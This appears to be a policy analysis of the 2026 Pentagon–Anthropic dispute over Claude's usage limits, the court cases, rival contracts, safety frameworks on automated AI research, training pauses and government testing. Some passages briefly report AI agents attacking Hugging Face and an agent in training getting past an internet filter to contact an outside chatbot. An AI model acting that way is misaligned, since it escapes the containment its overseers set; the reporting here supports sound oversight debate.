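US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these among the undisputed facts. The Pentagon worked under the restrictions for about two years, and during that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

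In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* dates this demand to September 2025, based on a petition Anthropic later filed in court. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

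Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, when he signed an AI strategy memo. In it, the Department of War (2026) orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The rest of the memo is about speed. Vendors must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and staff must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Seven priority projects cover subjects such as swarms, battle management, simulation and office work. None of the public descriptions mentions AI systems that do AI research or train a successor model, but the memo also has a classified annex with further initiatives.

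From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that it was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection. He gave different reasons for his refusal on surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. New legislation could resolve much of this concern.

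The two sides seem to have come fairly close to an agreement. *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's own language, but Anthropic thought they would let the department set the limits aside when it saw fit. For example, according to the blogger thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight and an ability to shut the system down "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a way out of the promise. The blogger, who relied partly on private sources, believes the last real disagreement was over analyzing large amounts of commercial data about Americans.

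Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. Or he might instead compel it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On February 26, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

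### The designation and the two lawsuits

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

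The formal paperwork followed on March 3. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic had become "hostile" and might disable or alter its models during a military operation. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said he thought they were "very close". The same day, Anthropic received the letter announcing its designation.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate case. The cases had different outcomes, mainly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

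Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended Anthropic's designation under that section on March 26 and set it aside on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an American company openly insisting on contract terms did not meet the statute's definition. The government won only on a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against individual agencies. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

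The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

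On September 25, the panel upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive and that Anthropic had manipulated the product's design by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none.

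The two courts disagree about the First Amendment. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, and she did not believe Congress had intended this.

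The courts also described the technology differently. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. The company could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system built on Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. The majority cited, among other evidence, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also considered. She noted that the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

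Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon already has, but it could train the next one to refuse more requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch obvious refusals, though perhaps not rare ones.

Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The company also warned that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Civil Rights Litigation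 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defense work, though contractors may use it for other customers.

### The agreements with other companies

OpenAI began negotiating on Wednesday, February 25 and signed on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that this was too fast and said he had wanted to calm the conflict. OpenAI publicly disagreed with Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. It also claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. By then xAI had also agreed to put its Grok model on the classified cloud.

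Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, in classified systems. Google's and xAI's agreements were still unreleased in September, so outsiders could not compare their limits with OpenAI's. Hegseth's memo had ordered "any lawful use" language for all such contracts by July, so the May agreements probably contain it.

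### Three ways to write a limit

Anthropic's two limits explicitly prohibit the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law would allow it. The Pentagon objected to this, and in his memorandum Michael complained of terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" still needs to define the term, because American law has no standard meaning for it and the parties could disagree about whether a given search counts. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic could present this as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably think it gave the company a veto.

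OpenAI's February agreement relied more on existing law. The part OpenAI published, quoted by the blogger thezvi, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions that mostly refer to other rules. For example, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy and can change it. OpenAI argued that the agreement locked in the laws and policies then in force, but most of the lawyers whose opinions thezvi had seen disagreed.

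In early March, Altman announced amendments that came closer to a named prohibition. Under the new text, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, called the language an improvement if both sides applied it in good faith, but he also showed how a hostile government lawyer could get around it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment mentions, defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching a commercial broker's location data is only data analysis.

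By the summer, OpenAI was describing its limits in absolute terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's national security principles of July 8. According to the principles, OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The February text was weaker on weapons, prohibiting their direction by OpenAI's technology only where some other rule required human control. Either OpenAI later negotiated a stricter clause, or its principles simplify the contract. The heavily redacted version that the government released doesn't show which.

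OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards that it runs itself. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on "edge" hardware such as a computer aboard a drone. The company's safety software can refuse requests, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. A cloud model is easier to supervise and cut off than one that runs on a weapon. But it is unclear whether the Pentagon must accept a refusal when the requested use is lawful. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI denies having accepted, would make such refusals harder to defend.

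The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes safeguards of this kind legally riskier. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulation" regardless of motive, OpenAI's safety measures could count too. Hegseth would still have to show that they endangered national security and that no milder remedy was available, and he would have difficulty arguing that safeguards his department had agreed to came as a surprise. A company that added new safeguards without the Pentagon's consent would be in a weaker legal position.

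Developers could write limits on automated AI research in any of these forms:

| Form of limit | Who decides what it covers | Effect if a military customer wanted a model to do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Named prohibition | The parties when they draft it, and a court if they later disagree | Could forbid the work even though no law does |
| Reference to existing law | Mostly the Pentagon, which interprets the law and writes its own policies | None while no federal law forbids the work |
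| Safeguards that the company runs | The company, as long as the Pentagon accepts its refusals | Could make the model refuse, or alert cleared staff if they can see the work |

### Elected officials or vendors

The Pentagon's main argument, as Hegseth wrote, is that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president who misuses AI, but not a company's chief executive. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the department.

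Its other argument is practical. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and they can be less certain of this when the supplier keeps some control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping a say over lawful military uses. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that the think tank later filed a brief that used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against the company.

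Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It says it has never objected to a particular operation. The government disputes this because an unnamed Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in one operation. However, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Anthropic claims that a developer may decide what it sells and that it knows better than its customers where its models fail. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

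OpenAI takes a position between the two. In its July principles, it says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. But it also wants limits in its own contracts until Congress acts.

The Pentagon's argument would be very strong against a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle, but Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. The argument is weaker against a company that says openly, before signing, what it will not provide, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else, as it did on the day of its own deadline.

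A use can also be lawful without elected representatives having considered it. Where Congress has passed no law, the phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to executive officials. If the Pentagon's principle is that elected government should set the limits, that principle supports a limit Congress enacts on automated AI research, and gives the Pentagon no reason to expect an exemption Congress did not write.

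### From limits on use to limits on research

Like Anthropic's two limits, a company's promise to restrict its own automated AI research is a rule that the company wrote and no statute requires. The Pentagon has shown that it will bargain over such rules and may punish a company that keeps them. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related customers and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two newer Claude models for 18 days, though this may have been unrelated to the dispute.

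The punishment was not complete, however. Harris and Cho note that public use of Claude surged after the government's actions. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, only weeks after the designation. A developer whose product the government badly wants can apparently keep an unwelcome rule and still do some government business.

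The "all lawful uses" clause matters for AI research because people can use models to do that research. Suppose military staff told a coding agent on a classified network to design and train a better model. No federal law forbids this, so it would be a lawful use. A developer that had signed the clause could not object under the contract unless another term named the activity.

The clause is much less useful to a developer that wants to avoid a civilian limit on its own research, because it governs what the Pentagon may do with a model and does not require the developer to do anything. If a statute banned automated AI research, that research would be unlawful and the clause would not cover it. The clause also does not conflict with a reporting duty under a law such as SB 53. No known term in the 2026 agreements requires or mentions automated AI research.

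The Pentagon might therefore not fight a limit on research as hard as it fought limits on use. It would have less immediate reason to, because Anthropic's prohibitions restricted what the military could do with a product it already had, whereas a pause in training would affect only products that don't exist yet. Delaying a new model also wouldn't breach the January memo's 30-day requirement, since that period starts with the model's public release. But Hegseth describes military AI as a race in his memo and insists on the newest models, so a long pause by every American developer would probably meet resistance.

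Anthropic's conduct is also evidence against the full claim, because the company gave up a defense contract to keep its limits, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted fewer restrictions. But Anthropic is only one company and it chose the limits itself, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a rule imposed by someone else.

The government might also override a developer's research limit. Hegseth came closest to this when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get an existing model without restrictions, but he never invoked it. The act lets the president require companies to put defense orders first, but it is unclear whether it could force a developer to train a model it had decided not to build. A court would also have to consider whether such an order violated the company's constitutional rights.

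If one developer refused to let its models do AI research for the military, the Pentagon might not need to force it, because officials could ask another. OpenAI signed the day after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and by May the department had at least eight other suppliers. A federal statute could bind all developers at once, and it would be harder for the Pentagon to set aside, because the "Barrier Removal Board" created by Hegseth's January memo can waive requirements that slow AI adoption only if they do not come from a statute.

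## Company safety frameworks and the training pauses of 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over promises about how customers use a model. Frontier developers have also made promises about how they build models, mostly in company safety frameworks, which are published policies that require particular safeguards once a model reaches particular capabilities. A company can rewrite its framework, but a defense contract could let it technically keep a promise while doing work that the promise seems to rule out. This could happen only if the promise were strict enough to block the work and its wording didn't cover work for the government.

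### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automation causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

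This second test is met only if Anthropic sees or expects capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate both with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. A year at double speed would contain two such increases and multiply it by about 81.

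The July version also clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore automate much of its research without meeting the second test if something else, such as a chip shortage, held down the overall pace.

Anthropic seems to be close to the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In its stock market listing documents, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the current definition, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute opposes the race to build self-improving AI and published the quotation to criticize Anthropic. In November,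 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), though it is unclear which part.

Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans stronger security, central logs of all critical AI development and published reports with outside review. It commits to delaying development in only two situations:

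- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then wait until its own safety measures were at least as good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

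Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay development that might be dangerous, whatever its competitors did. It weakened that pledge on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, but the timing alone does not show that the Pentagon caused the change. Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules, and argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

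The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that nothing in the new policy is a real commitment, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the listing documents as making automated research the core of Anthropic's business plan. A company that tells investors it intends to do this research, under a policy that mostly allows it, hardly needs a defense contract to get permission. Such a contract could matter more for what Anthropic has to publish.

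### A government project under Anthropic's policy

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has deployed publicly, as well as any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

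If Anthropic signed a contract to have its agents design a successor model on its own computers, that rule would require the next report to cover the agents' model. The policy has no exemption for government customers and applies regardless of who pays for the research.

A model that only a government uses is harder to classify. Anthropic has not deployed it publicly in the ordinary sense, and "internally deployed" may not describe it either once it runs on a classified network. The policy doesn't mention such models. If an agency's own staff told one to do AI research, Anthropic might not have to cover it in a Risk Report, though it could choose to. This gap matters little while government versions stay close to public models, because a report on the public model covers most of the same capabilities, but it would matter much more if a government had a model stronger than any public one.

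Anthropic may also redact its reports to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties". But it has to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic could therefore remove a passage because of a secret contract, but readers would still know that something was missing. SB 53's clause on federal contracts is weaker because it lets a developer withhold a filing without telling anyone.

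If a report covers a model past the automated research threshold, and redactions would prevent a reader from assessing the risk, Anthropic must also show a fuller version to at least one external reviewer. It may redact that version only to obey legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. This exception is narrow for trade secrets, but it covers classified facts, which Anthropic could not lawfully show to a reviewer without a security clearance. The same restriction affects its promise to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Anthropic could look for reviewers and staff with clearances, but the policy doesn't require it to.

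Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A contract for automated research should therefore reach that officer, but no outsider has to approve it. SB 53 may not help much either, because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act, and Anthropic addresses the act's requirements in separate documents. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not automatically break state law.

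The gap for government models is in tension with the policy's aims. Anthropic recommends that any developer past the threshold show that its products won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, whoever uses them, including users "backed by top-tier states". It also expects that the danger of sabotage by AI systems may eventually extend to systems inside governments.

### What Anthropic says about Claude Gov

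Claude Gov is the closest known example of a government-only model from Anthropic. The company trains Claude to follow a published "constitution" that describes the values and behavior it wants the model to have. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, and the company acknowledges that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. It is unclear whether Claude Gov is one of them.

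When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and would refuse less often when handling classified material. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, Claude Gov could still refuse requests. Separate monitoring software could also block requests or flag them for later analysis.

He adds that Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. Both could be true if a few cleared engineers saw queries inside government facilities while the company had no access from outside. This matters for automated research because engineers on site might notice an agency using Claude Gov to design a new model, but staff at Anthropic's headquarters would not.

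These safeguards all concern how Claude Gov behaves once an agency has it. They don't limit how Anthropic trains the model, and no public account suggests that AI systems developed it as a successor to the commercial Claude.

### The other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, was stricter than Anthropic's current policy. It set two levels for AI self-improvement:

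- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A developer near this level would have a reason to look for an exemption. But the levels depended on what a model could do, regardless of the customer, and the framework covered important agents that OpenAI used only internally. The framework did let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may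 have changed.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also had two levels for automated research. One was for models that had substantially sped up AI progress, and the other was for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google planned to review the safety of such models before using them internally on a large scale.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. A company with no threshold for automated research has made no promise about it that a defense contract could get around. Both frameworks predate SB 53's requirements on the internal use of models. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI now treats models built for governments differently from other models.

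### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

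OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. It came after an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon afterward held back a new model that had done poorly in safety tests.

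It is unclear whether either company exempted government customers, or whether their defense work continued. A pause in training would not have kept the Pentagon from using models it already had, but it could have stopped OpenAI from refining its Mission Models, which is a form of training. OpenAI described its September pause by type of work and type of model, so on its face the pause covered a military version of one of its newest models but not a version of an older one. Taken literally, the pause also stopped military staff from running the newest models as agents, though OpenAI may have meant only its own use.

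Even if defense work continued, that would not show that a company had moved paused research into it. A new military training project that began during a pause and resembled the commercial work that had stopped would be stronger evidence, but no such project is publicly known.

A pause gives a company a motive for such a move, since idle chips cost money and competitors may catch up. But the known contracts would pay for very little of the work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. The maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements would cover about four days of that spending.

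The companies could also end these pauses without anyone's permission. Anthropic could likewise drop its 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is unclear whether that wait applies to models for government customers.

### Evaluators, auditors and a draft treaty

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) lists them as permanent, employee-level access for independent evaluators, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk praised the essay but did not commit xAI to giving evaluators this access. According to thezvi, Anthropic will take the other two steps only if the rest of the industry does.

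Embedded evaluators would know much more about automated research than regulators who rely on a company's filings. They could see how many agents were running and what the agents were working on. But in a classified project, employee-level access would not be enough, because most employees can't see that work either. Evaluators without clearances might still notice a secret training run on the company's own computers, since it would occupy many chips for weeks, but they would be unlikely to notice one in a government facility.

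The proposals for pacing AI development are still vague about what they would cover. The July statement by employees of AI companies, for instance, set no rule, so there was nothing to exempt military work from. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would be a natural place to settle whether research for the Pentagon counts toward a limit.

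President Trump at first dismissed the idea of new controls, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* (2026) reports. But on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company would not need a defense contract to avoid these commitments, because the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

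It is unclear whether the accord's auditors may examine classified projects. They would need security clearances, which the government controls. The administration that oversees the accord also runs the Pentagon, so it could let auditors into a military research program or keep them out, and civilian regulators in California or Brussels would have no say in the decision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

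A treaty binds the governments that join it, so unless the treaty allowed it, none of them could escape their obligations by having their military or a contractor do the research. An exemption for military programs would defeat the purpose of this draft, which is written for parties that don't trust each other. If the United States could train a prohibited model on a classified network, China would have little reason to stop its own military from doing the same.

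The drawback is that inspectors, or at least their instruments, would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons sites, but those inspectors count large physical objects. Checking what a chip is computing without learning military secrets is a harder technical problem. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

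### Testing by the security agencies

The United States has so far moved toward giving security agencies a larger part in testing frontier models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", but must first consult several other officials.

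The departments also had to design a process for developers to submit models voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, including nondisclosure rules.

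NIST, which had earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, now has only a consulting role in this process. This is arguably a sensible choice of experts, since the NSA knows more about advanced hacking than any civilian regulator. There are also good reasons to keep tests of cyber capabilities secret. A public test could show attackers which techniques work, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen.

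The less favorable reading is that the order moves oversight out of public view and gives it to a customer. The NSA, which reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos, may want the strongest possible hacking tool and may judge its risks differently than an agency that has no use for such a tool. If the NSA decided that a model was safe enough, outsiders could not check the benchmark or the result.

The earlier civilian system was also fairly closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that its agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The order replaced this system with a more secret one. NIST could publish its findings if Congress required it to, as the Whitesides bill would partly do for automated research, but publishing classified results would be much harder.

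OpenAI has not pushed for testing by the intelligence agencies. Broadband Breakfast reports that in July its chief global affairs officer supported federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. In October, the company told Governor Newsom that it supported mandatory annual audits by independent bodies. Neither position suggests that OpenAI is trying to bring all oversight under military secrecy.

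The order does little to help a developer hide automated research. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The period of government access is tied to a planned release, so the government might never get access to a model that the company only uses internally. Letting the NSA test a model also does not exempt the developer from any other law. A testing agreement with strict secrecy terms could conceivably trigger SB 53's clause on federal contracts, but the order's nondisclosure rules seem meant mainly to protect developers' secrets while the government has access to their models.

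On August 5, a few days after the order's 60-day deadline, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and the companies were proposing ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Secrecy could be reasonable if the measures described weaknesses in how developers contain their agents, since publishing them would help attackers. But the companies had a financial interest in the outcome, and the public cannot tell whether the measures restrict automated research, permit it or don't cover it.

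The case for secrecy is also much weaker for automated research than for hacking. Publishing an exploit makes it more dangerous, but knowing the share of a company's research done by AI systems gives an attacker almost nothing to use. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some such figures. The security agencies could keep their cyber tests classified while a civilian body collected and published the figures on automated research.

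## The Genesis Mission and classified computing

A developer that moved automated AI research into a government program would need computers, researchers and money there. The most obvious public candidate is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy began in November 2025 to apply AI to science. Its planned computers are powerful enough to train a large general-purpose model. But the mission's published goals are scientific, and its budget would cover only days of a frontier developer's computing.

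### Aims and partners

President Trump created the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows.

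Department of Energy staff are preparing to run these agents in large numbers. The department's *What is ModCon?* (2026) describes software meant to coordinate thousands of models and agents at once. In one demonstration on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, an open model from Meta handled 1.4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, in 35 minutes.

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories do open science, and some also design nuclear weapons, so the mission includes both public and classified work. In February 2026, the department announced 26 challenges for the mission, ranging from fusion power and critical minerals to nuclear deterrence (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons, handles the security-focused challenges through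 a separate process (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, 2026). Any secret AI research in the mission would more likely be under that process than in the open science program.

At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed memorandums of understanding with the department, according to the think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Members of the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI tokens or expertise in return for access to the department's data, staff and facilities. The consultancy Everglade's *The Genesis Mission* puts the commitments at $800 million from 40 partners. Because the companies help pay for the government's research, the arrangement would be an odd way for a developer to finance its own.

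The executive order gives more support to the last step of the full claim, bringing results back into commercial products. It directs the energy secretary to set clear policies on ownership, trade secrets and commercialization, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments. It also requires strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification and export rules.

### Is research on AI within its scope?

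The order's stated purpose includes "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which is broad enough to cover research on AI itself. But none of the challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* concerns building better general-purpose AI. The closest are the ones on data centers and microelectronics. The microelectronics challenge would use AI to help design more efficient chips, including chips for AI. Better chips would speed up AI research, but new designs take years to reach production. The secretary reviews the list every year and could add a challenge on AI research without a new law.

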